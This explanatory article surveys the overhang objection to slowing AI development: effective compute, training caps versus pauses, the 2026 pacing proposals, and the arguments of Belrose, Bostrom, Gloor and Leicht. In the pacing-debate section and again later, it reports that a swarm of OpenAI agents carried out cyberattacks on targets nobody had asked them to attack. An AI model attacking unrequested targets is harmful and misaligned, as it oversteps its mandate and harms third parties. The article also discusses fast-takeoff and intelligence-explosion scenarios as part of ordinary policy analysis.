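# Compute and Algorithmic Overhang as an Objection to Slowing AI Development

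## What an overhang is and how it became an argument against slowing down

In AI policy, an overhang is the gap between how capable AI systems are and how capable developers could quickly make them with existing chips and methods, if they wanted to and were allowed to. The overhang objection to slowing AI development is that this gap widens if a law or an agreement holds back the most capable systems while chip production and research continue. When the restraint ends, the argument goes, progress comes in a jump that may be harder to manage than a steady climb. Many people who raise the objection worry about the jump because they think advanced AI is dangerous. Their opponents answer that the jump would be smaller than feared, or that rules can hold back chips and research as well.

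### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

"Compute" means both the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the amount of calculation those chips do. Training is the long calculation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model. Frontier training means training the most capable models of the day, usually with the most compute.

Better algorithms can substitute for computing hardware. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of capability. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives the example of a program that plays the board game Go, which can reach the same strength with a lot of hardware and poor algorithms or with less hardware and good ones. Effective compute combines both factors by multiplying compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency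 since some reference date.

In an invented example, the largest training run in the reference year uses 10^26 arithmetic operations. Two years later, developers have the chips for a run four times as large, and their methods need only a third of the compute for the same result. A run that uses both has an effective compute of 4 × 10^26 × 3, or 1.2 × 10^27, twelve times the reference year's figure.

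Suppose a rule had capped every run at 10^26 operations for those two years but did not restrict research. Developers could still have used the better methods under the cap, so their effective compute would have tripled, and the overhang would be the remaining factor of four. If the rule had stopped all frontier training, the overhang would be the full factor of twelve. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay from a group that researches the future of AI, suggests measuring overhang in orders of magnitude (powers of ten) of training compute. On that scale, the overhang is about 0.6 with the cap and about 1.1 with the full stop.

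The factor of four in the example is a compute overhang, which consists of existing chips that nobody is using for frontier training. The factor of three is an algorithmic overhang, which consists of methods that researchers have found but no frontier model uses yet. Algorithmic overhang is harder to prevent, because researchers can keep making progress through small experiments or just by thinking. Suppose a government made AI companies spend all their compute on running existing models for outside customers. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours slowing down, concedes that human researchers would still make inference more efficient, and that companies might generate training data beforehand and store it for later.

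A freeze on chips would not rule out a jump either. *Will AI R and D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research group Forethought, finds that AI software probably improves faster than the research effort needed for those improvements grows. If so, AI systems that do the research themselves would speed up their own progress despite diminishing returns, and the first systems to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months on fixed hardware. The paper also lists the fixed supply of compute as a major obstacle to this.

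### The older meaning and the newer one

"Overhang" originally had a meaning in AI discussions that was unrelated to regulation. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody writes the software. Many such systems would then be running soon after the first. If the software comes while hardware is still expensive, the first powerful systems stay rare. *Why We Need Friendly AI* explains the idea using Moore's law, the long-running doubling of computing power. If chips keep getting cheaper while the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to find, then once those algorithms are discovered, AI systems can copy themselves across the existing machines and soon outnumber people. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, an entry on a forum where much of this debate has taken place, focuses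 on a new algorithm that suddenly exploits existing computing power far more efficiently than earlier ones did.

One reader of the *Cruxes* essay guessed that it probably took about 10,000 chips to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and takes about eight to run it. If those guesses are right, the chips that trained the model could afterwards run about 1,250 copies of it.

Bostrom treated a hardware overhang mainly as a reason to be wary of faster chips. According to the reading guide's summary, more hardware means a larger overhang and so a faster intelligence explosion, which is a very rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems that improve AI. People would have less opportunity to respond, it would be harder to limit how much hardware an AI could get, and small, less careful projects would have a better chance of reaching an intelligence explosion first. Bostrom thought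 more hardware was bad on balance, although a faster explosion would make it more likely that a single power ends up in charge, which would avoid some of the dangers of competition.

But there are two ways to keep a hardware overhang small. One is to slow chip progress, and the other is to speed up software progress so that powerful AI arrives before chips become plentiful. People who think chip progress will continue regardless are left with the second, which can easily lead them to oppose a slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a 2023 essay that he preferred powerful AI to come soon, partly because the compute overhang would then be smaller. But he did not oppose slowing down, and thought developers would probably need to coordinate to do so at critical moments.

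In the newer meaning, the gap arises because a rule or promise stops developers from building something more capable, even though they know how to or could find out quickly. A political event, rather than a discovery as in the older meaning, then frees them to use the accumulated hardware. A discovery that suddenly makes old chips far more useful could come with or without a slowdown, so that possibility alone does not count against slowing down. The objection depends on the extra gap that the slowdown creates.

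*Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026), a business analysis hostile to slowing down, uses "overhang" for problems that AI companies face because their models improve so quickly. Slower improvement would shrink these overhangs, whereas the objection discussed here holds that slowing down enlarges overhangs. Thompson suspects that this shrinking makes a slowdown convenient for the companies. Someone can believe in either kind of overhang without believing in the other.

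### The argument in five premises

Laid out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. Restraint holds capability down. For a time developers build weaker systems than they could have built. How much weaker depends on what the rule leaves open, since any gain that developers may still use narrows the gap. Estimates of what piles up during a slowdown have to allow for this.
2. The inputs keep growing. Factories go on making chips and researchers go on finding better methods. The test here is how much of each accumulates over a slowdown of a given length, and whether limits can cover chips and algorithms too.
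3. The restraint ends, and ends suddenly. A law may expire, a court may strike it down, a government may take fright at a rival's progress, or a developer may find a way round the rule. If regulators instead raise the ceiling a little at a time, the stored inputs come into use at the pace the regulators choose. So it matters how restraint is likely to end, and what happens when it does.
4. The gap closes fast. This is catch-up growth: progress that is faster than before the pause and returns towards the old trend. In one simple model developers leap straight back to the curve they would have followed; in another they resume at the old rate, and a pause of one year costs one year for good. AI Impacts places the truth somewhere in between and does not claim to know where. The relevant evidence is how quickly stored inputs become capability, and what earlier pauses show.
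5. Closing the gap fast is more dangerous than covering the same ground steadily. Here the question is whether a faster climb later carries more total danger, once the quieter years before it are in the sum.

The argument needs both premise 3 and premise 4 to be true. AI Impacts points out that what developers would do without a rule does not matter if the rule is stable and nobody can evade it. A sudden repeal also does little harm if developers then need years to catch up.

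Even if all five premises hold, they could support either a weak or a strong conclusion. Let B be the safety gained from a slowdown through more research and better-prepared institutions, J the extra danger from the jump if it happens, and p the chance that it happens. The slowdown's net effect on safety is then B − pJ. The weak conclusion is that pJ is greater than zero, so an overhang takes away some of the benefit of slowing. The strong conclusion is that pJ is greater than B, so slowing reduces safety overall.

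The weak conclusion is easy to accept, but it leaves the policy question open, because someone who wants a slowdown can accept it and design one with a smaller J or p. Only the strong conclusion would count against slowing at all, and it requires magnitudes that the five premises don't include. AI Impacts calls the general claim that slowing AI is bad for safety because of overhang "far too strong", since some ways of slowing, such as making compute more expensive, don't leave a stock of unused chips.

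### Four kinds of restraint

How large J is depends on what sort of restraint one has in mind, and people on both sides often leave this unsaid.

A pause temporarily stops frontier training or capability research at one developer, in one country or everywhere. It creates the largest overhang, because neither new chips nor new methods reach frontier models while it lasts. A training cap is a legal or agreed limit on the compute used in one training run. AI Impacts treats it as the central case for the objection, because developers could quickly increase the compute in a run once the cap ended, and chip production continues in the meantime.

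Pacing slows capability research without stopping it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sorts the proposals into input limits, which reduce the resources going into AI development, safety gates, which developers must pass before they go further, and speed limits, which cap how much progress they may make at a time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose an input limit that would shift chips from capability research to serving customers and safety work. The chips would stay in the data centres, and a company could return them to research if the rule lapsed. Leicht favours pacing but thinks a pause would be a blunder, because developers would halt and then resume from a worse position. This argument is close to the overhang objection, but it applies only to pauses.

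A chip limit restricts how many advanced chips manufacturers may make or who may buy them. It directly weakens premise 2 for compute, but not for algorithms.

### The pacing debate of 2026

This argument was mostly about hypothetical policies until July 2026, when 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research could advance AI capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing development, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

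Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did so in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. His three-step plan began with outside evaluators embedded in each company, followed by coordination among companies in democracies and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He stated explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training.

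The essay bears on the overhang dispute mostly through B. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models, so an extra year or two is now worth far more. If he is right, the jump has to be correspondingly worse for the strong conclusion to follow. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the essay, and objects to letting the industry police itself.

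In a second, more detailed essay published on November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons in that passage are the danger of authoritarian states getting there first, the benefits of AI, and a belief that safe development is possible, but not overhang. The proposed speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a markedly better model to improve future ones. Anthropic itself would try 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), who wants development to stop, found the offer almost too small to comment on.

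Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, roughly estimated the effects of these measures using AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A 60-to-90-day waiting period, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Delaying a large training run by six weeks while research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but the second result shows that limiting one input may achieve little when the others keep growing.

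Pachocki has since suggested a broader approach. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

Delays of days or weeks leave little time for an overhang to build up, so the objection has more force against the longer slowdowns that Amodei's critics want. Lifland thinks that bringing the risk very low would take many years, and so would probably require an international agreement, because AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States halted alone. The group accepts that such an agreement could leave "dry tinder", a large stock of compute that nobody is using to advance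 capabilities. It warns that if the agreement then dissolved, that compute could drive a very fast takeoff from roughly human-level research ability to something far beyond it.

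## The case that slowing down stores up a dangerous jump

AI Futures Project thinks the danger of building up unused compute is worth accepting to gain time. People who raise the overhang objection think this trade is worse than it looks, and some think slowing down is more dangerous than carrying on.

### Altman's argument for building sooner

In his 2023 OpenAI essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Sam Altman writes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, could arrive soon or far in the future. The takeoff from the first AGI to much more powerful successors could be slow or fast. He writes that many at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was an early AGI with a slow takeoff. An early AGI seemed to make coordination easier. It also seemed to make a slow takeoff more likely, because the compute overhang would be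 smaller.

The essay doesn't spell out the second reason, but it probably rests on the world's stock of AI chips growing every year. If the first AGI arrives while chips are scarce, training it will take a large part of what any developer can get, and its developer will have to wait for new chips and data centres before training a much stronger successor. If the same system arrives ten years later, its developer can scale it up at once on existing chips. Scarcity therefore slows progress after AGI, which Altman wants so that people have time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

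The same essay suggests that the most advanced developers may at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute for new models. Altman did not discuss a legal pause. The argument therefore supports only the weak conclusion that overhang is a drawback of delay. It doesn't compare that drawback with the possible benefits of delay.

### Belrose's argument against a pause

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made that comparison and argued against pausing. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) says that engineers make complex systems safe by repeatedly observing how they behave and correcting them. This works for AI as long as each system is only modestly more capable than the last, because researchers can use well-tested older systems to help correct the new one. In a fast takeoff, researchers don't have time to repeat this process, and the new system may be smarter than its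 developers and all their trusted AI systems together. Belrose thinks that almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what its developers intended) comes from fast takeoffs, and that even a fairly abrupt rise in capabilities is much riskier than a smooth one.

Belrose expects AI capabilities to rise smoothly by default. Returns to extra training compute diminish quite sharply, and better measures show that abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in language models grew gradually. On this view, a pause would replace a fairly safe path with a dangerous one.

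The danger comes from hardware that keeps improving during a pause. Most pause proposals of the time, including the Future of Life Institute's open letter, covered AI software but not chip research. Chips are politically harder to restrict because the graphics processors (GPUs) that train AI models also have many uses in consumer electronics, business and science. Between 2006 and 2021, GPU computing power per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. If a government lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole gain immediately.

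Those are long pauses, and at the same rate a one-year pause would store up a gain of only about a third. But the figures include only cheaper chips, not growth in spending or better algorithms.

Belrose thinks lifting the pause gradually would help only in part, since the hardware that developers may legally use would still have to improve faster than it would have without a pause. Belrose also doubts that governments would keep to a careful schedule. The essay assumes that a real pause would cover only some Western countries. Other countries would keep advancing, and as they caught up, pressure would grow to lift the pause as soon as possible. This assumption is in some tension with the argument about a dangerous jump, because if other countries keep building better models, the world would still see intermediate systems during the pause, and the jump would be confined to the countries that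 stopped.

Belrose concludes that unless governments implement a pause perfectly, the overhang will probably add more catastrophic risk than the extra safety research removes. This is the strong conclusion, pJ > B, although the essay gives no numbers for either side. The argument relies heavily on a low estimate of B. A pause in 2023 would have limited safety researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models, which Belrose thought developers could already align pretty well. Belrose compares this to the years before GPT-3's release in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general AI system to experiment on and produced theories that, in Belrose's view, did very little good.

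That part of the essay is out of date, because a pause today would leave researchers with models far more capable than GPT-4. Amodei thinks they can learn a lot from these models. The point about hardware doesn't depend on when a pause happens. Belrose's overall position doesn't depend on overhang, since Belrose would oppose even a global pause that worked, because the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny.

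### Why a training cap alone is the hardest case

The objection is hardest to answer when the only rule is a cap on the size of training runs. Compute and algorithmic knowledge both keep growing under such a cap. Companies still need chips to serve customers, and the income from those customers pays for more. Researchers can keep testing ideas in experiments small enough to stay under the cap.

A full pause stores up more overhang in a given year than a cap does, but a cap becomes less effective over time. In the earlier hypothetical example, better methods triple the effective compute available under a fixed cap within two years, so capability rises. To keep capability level, regulators would have to lower the cap from 10^26 operations to about 3.3 × 10^25. Developers would then be using a twelfth of the effective compute within their reach. With a cap alone, regulators must either let capability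 rise or store up a bigger jump.

After a cap ends, developers also need to build little before scaling up training, because many of the chips are already running older models for customers. Joining those chips into one very large training run still takes some engineering.

Enforcement also becomes harder. Belrose expects developers to exploit loopholes, for example by building models that are smaller than the rule's threshold but use their size more efficiently. Belrose also expects training hardware to become so cheap and compact that governments struggle to track it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes the extreme case, where a pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer-grade hardware and nobody can govern them any more.

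### What makes a jump worse than a steady climb

A jump leaves less time to study models that are nearly dangerous. Suppose effective compute grows twelvefold over two years, and a developer releases six models along the way. Each has about one and a half times the effective compute of the one before, and researchers get four months to study it before the next arrives. If the developer stops for two years instead, it could then make the whole twelvefold increase in one training run. Researchers would have spent those two extra years studying only the old model.

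Bostrom gives a reason to think such early years are less valuable than later ones. Before AGI exists, safety researchers don't know which algorithms they will have to make safe. Once they have the system, they can probe it, raise its capabilities slowly and use it to help with the safety research. Bostrom therefore models safety progress as very rapid in the first weeks or months after AGI becomes available, and slower after that. This is an assumption about research that nobody has yet done. If it is right, a jump would shorten the most valuable period for safety research.

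Weaker models also fail in ways that people can recover from. In its essay, OpenAI argues for releasing less powerful systems early for this reason, so that developers face fewer situations in which they have only one chance to get things right. People were still able to respond to the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, for example. Developers who skipped that level of capability might first encounter the same kind of failure in a system they could not stop. But small failures are useful only if somebody acts on them, which may well mean slowing down.

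Institutions need time too. OpenAI's essay says that a gradual transition lets people experience the benefits and drawbacks of AI, adapt the economy and put regulation in place while the stakes are fairly low. Leicht gives examples of how AI could progress faster than institutions can adapt even without a jump. Defenders against cyberattacks may still be coping with Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, when an open-source equivalent comes out. Passing a bill can take longer than a generation of models lasts, and a regulator who relies on quarterly reports may miss problems that arise between reports. A jump would make these problems worse, but Leicht offers them as reasons for pacing, and they count against fast progress whether or not it follows a pause.

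Plentiful chips would also let more developers reach the frontier at the same time. A cap stops the leaders from advancing while others catch up, so several companies may be equally advanced when it ends. Altman may have partly meant this when he said that an early AGI makes coordination easier, since fewer organisations have to agree when few can afford a frontier run.

A cap that lets everyone draw level would also take away the kind of pause Bostrom finds relatively attractive, in which the leading developer uses part of its lead to take extra precautions. The cap would do so perhaps just when the leader had most reason to pause. This kind of pause needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Bostrom thinks today's leads are a few months, so competition has already limited how long such a pause could last.

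Finally, a developer with more chips can run more copies of a new model as soon as it exists. If the model can do AI research, each copy is another researcher. The post *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* suggests that it might be safer to get ten expensive AI researchers in 2029 than to get 10,000 cheap ones in 2030. With the earlier start, people could see what such systems do while there were still only a few.

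### A toy model of the jump

The post builds this idea into a small mathematical model. It measures capability in orders of magnitude and adds up three terms:

capability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

Investment is the money spent on a training run, hardware efficiency is calculation per dollar, and software efficiency is capability per unit of calculation. Takeoff begins when the sum reaches 36, equivalent to 10^36 operations. The post refers to AI that can automate roughly 90% of intellectual work.

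The post defines an input's overhang as the fixed amount of improvement still to come from it. This is broader than the usual meaning because it includes methods nobody has found yet. Takeoff begins at a fixed total, so if one input has progressed less by then, the others must have contributed more. If a pause holds back software research, the world reaches takeoff with bigger and better machines and more software improvement left to find. Software matters most in the model because its overhang is the largest and AI researchers can use it up fastest.

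The speed at the start of takeoff is the sum, over the three inputs, of the size of the pool, the share of it that remains, and the rate at which developers use it up. The model has nine parameters:

- the sizes of the three pools (the one for investment is four orders of magnitude);
- three delays, which represent how long it takes to improve each input;
- a constant for the pace before takeoff, which uses up 0.37% of what remains in each pool every tenth of a year;
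- a constant for the pace during takeoff, set a hundred times higher and then divided by the delay for each input;
- a constant of 1/33, which scales the effect of AI copies on software research.

The author chose the two pace constants so that takeoff would begin around 2040.

The post assumes that a developer who spends a hundred times as much on training will train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data, and can then run ten times as many copies on the machine used for training. It also assumes that a hundred times as many copies of one researcher do only ten times as much research. Under these assumptions, the speed of software research grows with the fourth root of training spending, so spending 10,000 times as much would give a hundred times as many copies and make research ten times as fast.

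The author then made investment grow three times as fast before takeoff. The maximum takeoff speed rose from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude of effective compute per year with the effect of copies included, but only from 25.5 to 28 without it. The author concludes that pausing software research could likewise make takeoff faster and raise the risk of catastrophe.

These runs varied investment and did not simulate a pause. The post extends the result to pauses by analogy, because a pause that mainly slows software would leave the inputs out of balance in the same way. The author calls the speeds illustrative, set some parameters arbitrarily and warns that the post may be wrong in important ways. The post also leaves out the safety research that the extra time would allow, so it estimates something like J but not B. When the author raised investment in a larger published model of takeoff speeds,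 the results went in the same direction, but the author does not consider this enough to confirm the toy model. One commenter objected that the investment pool isn't fixed, since world spending on AI chips keeps growing, and that spending more now would leave the pool less time to grow. Another pointed out that technical limits determine the speed of takeoff only if nobody controls development, and that a pause might help establish that control.

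The model also fits poorly with Altman's argument. Its author expected early investment to slow takeoff but found the opposite. In the model, bringing AGI forward by spending more on training makes takeoff faster, unless spending would have reached its maximum by then anyway. Bringing it forward through better software makes takeoff slower. A cap on training that lasted until takeoff would therefore make takeoff slower, because developers would reach it with better software and smaller training machines. But the model counts only the copies that fit on the training machine, and developers under a cap could run more copies on the many other chips they would own.

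### How far Bostrom and Leicht take the objection

In his paper, Bostrom asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people now alive count. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Waiting may make the operation safer, but patients die in the meantime. Under many parameter settings, the best policy in his models is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. The models assume that a decision-maker can choose the date freely, and they don't include overhang.

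Overhang appears later in a list of fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. It might push AI work into the military by exempting national security, tempt parties to an international agreement to cheat, or become permanent. In the overhang scenario, hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, and AI then advances explosively in a world that has not adapted to weaker systems.

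Bostrom finds these routes plausible but gives them no probabilities, and says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A brief pause late in development, which Bostrom thinks could do the most good, would also give chips less time to pile up than a long pause started now.

Leicht wrote *Press Play To Continue* in spring 2026 in response to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt data centre construction. Leicht argues that AI has developed in a lucky way so far, partly because there is little or no compute overhang. Researchers have found each breakthrough about as early as the available chips allowed, so further progress has to wait for infrastructure. This gives people a chance to deal with risks as they appear, and regulators have to watch only a few large companies. Leicht adds that several private companies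 share the lead and that democracies control most of the supply chain. A pause would put these advantages at risk, because nobody knows whether they would still hold when development resumed.

*Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a critical reply, says this argument treats a pause like a fresh draw from a fixed set of possible futures, when the present one is better than average. This is a weakness in the argument, because people who design a pause can influence what follows it. The overhang objection also applies poorly to the bill, because halting data-centre construction would limit usable compute in the United States. Leicht's case against the bill relies more on the prospect that chips, money and researchers would move to other countries, and that supply chains would eventually bypass the bill's export controls.

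Leicht concludes, mostly on political grounds, that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause. Leicht expects Congress to pass a rushed domestic version first and leave the international treaty for later, and thinks the domestic version would make the world less safe. That could be true even if the later jump were small.

Leicht still supports pacing. Dean W. Ball, a policy writer who signed the pacing letter, says in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most signers Ball knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Such a slowdown would store up less overhang than a halt of the same length.

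The objection applies with more force to Lifland's preferred plan of pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to seek an agreement with China. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. China's progress would then determine the pace, and Belrose expects this kind of outside deadline to make a gradual exit very hard.

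## The case that the jump is overstated

Belrose's case depends on the jump after a pause being both large and fast. Many people who favour slowing down accept that unused chips and methods would pile up and that a sudden jump would be bad, but they think the benefit of the extra time would outweigh the harm.

### A side effect against a main effect

The essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, written in August 2023 and posted in 2024, starts by distinguishing claims that people often conflate. The strong conclusion is that the overhang makes a pause harmful on balance, and the weak conclusion is that it makes a pause less helpful than it looks. The essay mostly addresses the strong conclusion.

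The main effect of a pause is extra time, and an overhang is a side effect. The author accepts that a side effect can outweigh a main effect, but thinks people should presume otherwise until somebody has worked through the details. This is a sensible starting point, but only a presumption. It also assumes that the extra time is worth something, and Belrose thought that time spent with GPT-4 and weaker models was worth little.

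To examine the argument for steady progress, the author imagines capability rising from 0 to 10 points over ten time steps. In a steady climb, researchers spend one step at each level. If a pause holds capability at 0 until step 9 and capability then rises to 10 in one step, researchers barely see the levels in between.

The author thinks it is reasonable to prefer the steady climb under the example's assumptions, but one of those is that danger begins at 10 points. If it begins at 2, the steady climb reaches it at step 2, about seven steps before the paused world does. The example also assumes that developers recover all 10 points. The author expects them to recover fewer, partly because a pause would reduce demand for chips, research and infrastructure. Finally, the example assumes that what researchers learn from safe models also applies to dangerous ones.

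A pause helps outright if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during it. Suppose there is a 40% chance of dangerous AI within five years, and a five-year pause would prevent it from arriving in that time. Then there is a 40% chance that the pause gives people time to prepare that they would not otherwise have had. The author adds that the benefit shrinks as the chance of dangerous AI within five years falls, so people who expect it to be decades away would expect to gain less from the pause.

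One commenter objected that this works only if the pause blocks every route to superintelligence, including better chips and new learning algorithms. A training cap would leave some of those routes open.

### How fast developers would have to use up the overhang

People who worry about overhang often expect most useful safety research to happen shortly before superintelligence, using models that are nearly that capable. The essay's author points out that they also tend to expect this period to last only a couple of years even if there is no pause. A jump reduces the time researchers have to work only if it is shorter than the takeoff would have been without a pause.

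Suppose takeoff would have lasted two years without a pause, but developers pause for two years before it starts. The table shows how much of the takeoff period researchers lose if developers then make the same progress in 6, 12 or 24 months. The last column shows how useful each month of the pause must be, compared with a month of takeoff, to make up for the loss.

| Catch-up time | Takeoff time lost | Break-even value of a pause month |
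|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18 months | 75% of a takeoff month |
| 12 months | 12 months | 50% of a takeoff month |
| 24 months | none | 0 |

A longer pause lowers the break-even value if the catch-up time stays the same. With a five-year pause and a six-month catch-up, each month of the pause needs to be worth only 30% of a takeoff month. If there is only a 50% chance of a jump, the figure falls to 15%. But more chips also accumulate during a longer pause, which could make the catch-up faster.

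The disagreement is then about how useful the months of a pause are. Bostrom expects safety research to go much faster once AGI exists, which suggests that pausing before then would be of little use. Amodei's view that researchers can learn a lot from current models suggests that it would be more useful.

The author thinks the loss would be serious only if developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most. The author doubts they could do it that quickly, because some steps have to happen one after another.

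The size of the overhang also limits how much time researchers would lose. Suppose takeoff would normally multiply effective compute by a thousand over two years, at a steady rate. A twelvefold overhang, as in the earlier invented example, covers about nine months of that growth. If developers used it up overnight, researchers would lose those nine months but still have the other fifteen. This may be too optimistic, since developers with more chips could run more AI researchers and get through the rest of takeoff faster.

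Some supporters of a pause think overhang hardly matters, because they expect much more acceleration from taking humans out of AI research. On this view, if takeoff would last only six months anyway, a six-month catch-up makes nothing worse. The argument is strongest if AI systems can improve software quickly without extra chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the possibility that the need for compute-heavy experiments would slow them down. In that case, a large stock of spare chips would allow more experiments, and the overhang would matter more.

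The test is also less reassuring for people who expect slow progress right up to superintelligence, because they have more working time to lose. The author considers three reasons for expecting such slow progress.

- Greater intelligence might bring sharply diminishing returns. The author finds this implausible, and says that it would also make AI less dangerous overall.
- Greater intelligence might never produce a sudden change in what AI can do. The author thinks differences among humans already count against this.
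- Developers might align each model well enough to control how fast they build the next. The author thinks this would take far more global coordination than is likely.

The author concedes that people who hold either of the last two views might reasonably worry about overhang.

Diminishing returns are also a problem for Belrose, who expects smooth progress partly because extra training compute improves models less and less. If so, the compute stored up during a pause would also improve them less when developers used it, making the jump smaller. A 16-fold increase in compute could still be a large step.

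### Gloor's ramp-up argument

Altman favored building AGI early because he thought chips would be scarcer, making takeoff slower. Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, argues that this depends on the timing of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Gloor distinguishes two phases of compute growth. During ramp-up, the compute in the largest training runs grows because developers spend more and because each dollar buys more computation. Ramp-up ends when a run costs as much as the leading developer is willing to pay. After that, compute grows mainly because chips become cheaper, and slightly because the economy grows.

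Growth would be much slower in the second phase. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Trends in AI* that frontier training compute has grown fivefold per year since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold per year, while AI chip performance per dollar has grown by only 49% per year since 2023. A tenfold increase in compute takes less than a year and a half at the full rate, but nearly six years from cheaper chips alone.

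To see why the phase matters, suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion today, no developer will ever pay more than $100 billion for one, and costs and chip performance both follow Epoch AI's trends until costs reach that limit.

Suppose first that transformative AI requires 1,000 times today's training compute. Without a cap, developers reach their spending limit after about 3.7 years, with less than half the compute they need. Their compute then grows more slowly, because they have to wait about two more years for cheaper chips. If a cap instead holds spending at $1 billion for the whole period, chips are ten times more cost-effective by the end. Developers can then raise their spending a hundredfold and go from 10 times today's compute to 1,000 times in one step. The overhang objection is right in this case, because the cap turns a slow approach into a jump.

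If transformative AI requires only ten times today's compute, developers without a cap reach it in about 1.4 years for less than $6 billion, and can still increase spending about 17-fold. If a cap delays them by two years, they can then increase spending about 39-fold, because chips have become cheaper. Developers have room for a large jump in both cases, so going faster now mainly makes the jump come sooner, although the delay makes it somewhat bigger.

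Gloor concludes that people who oppose a cap because of overhang have two options. They can be confident that transformative AI won't arrive during ramp-up, though Gloor thinks nobody should be that confident. Or they can accept that things will probably go badly if it does arrive then, and argue that a slower takeoff in the other scenarios makes up for this.

Gloor objects to the second option because slowing down too late is irreversible, while slowing down too early might still turn out fine. If transformative AI is more than ten years away even without restrictions, a developer who evades an early cap can't yet build anything that threatens human survival. This is a good reason to take the risk of acting late seriously, but it is less relevant to the danger Belrose emphasises, which is a jump after an early cap ends.

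Gloor takes seriously a thought experiment that supports the other side. Suppose a developer had spent billions of dollars to train GPT-3 many years before its actual release. AI capabilities would now be further ahead, but alignment researchers would have had a useful model to study for much longer, and we might well prefer that world. Gloor replies that GPT-3 may have been an unusually informative step, and that nobody knows whether the rest of the ramp-up will lead to transformative AI.

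Gloor also doubts that governments can wait for the most valuable moment to slow down, as Bostrom's preference for a late pause would require. They may not recognise that moment. Even if they do, and restrict compute perfectly, better algorithms will keep raising capabilities, so they can't hold AI at that stage for long. Gloor therefore thinks they have to start somewhat earlier to gain the same amount of time.

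Gloor responds to the worry that a cap would let competitors catch up by arguing that leading developers would keep the models they had trained before the cap, which others would not be allowed to match for some years. Regulators could also let developers with good safety records train larger models. Gloor still considers having more developers at the frontier a drawback.

The argument is about limits on compute, so it doesn't address the warning about software pauses in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*.

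### Which phase 2026 is in

Developers are still ramping up their spending on compute. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's is growing fourfold per year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

A single training run costs much less than that. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to put the most expensive known run at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. Data on recent closed models are limited, so the true maximum may be higher. But Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that most research compute goes to other things, including experiments. A company could therefore make its largest run much bigger without increasing its budget.

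Borrowing doesn't seem to be the limit yet either. Lenders have provided nearly $50 billion for an infrastructure programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). The supply of chips, power and data centres is a bigger constraint. Albergotti reports in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (2026) that frontier companies were worried they had spent too little on compute.

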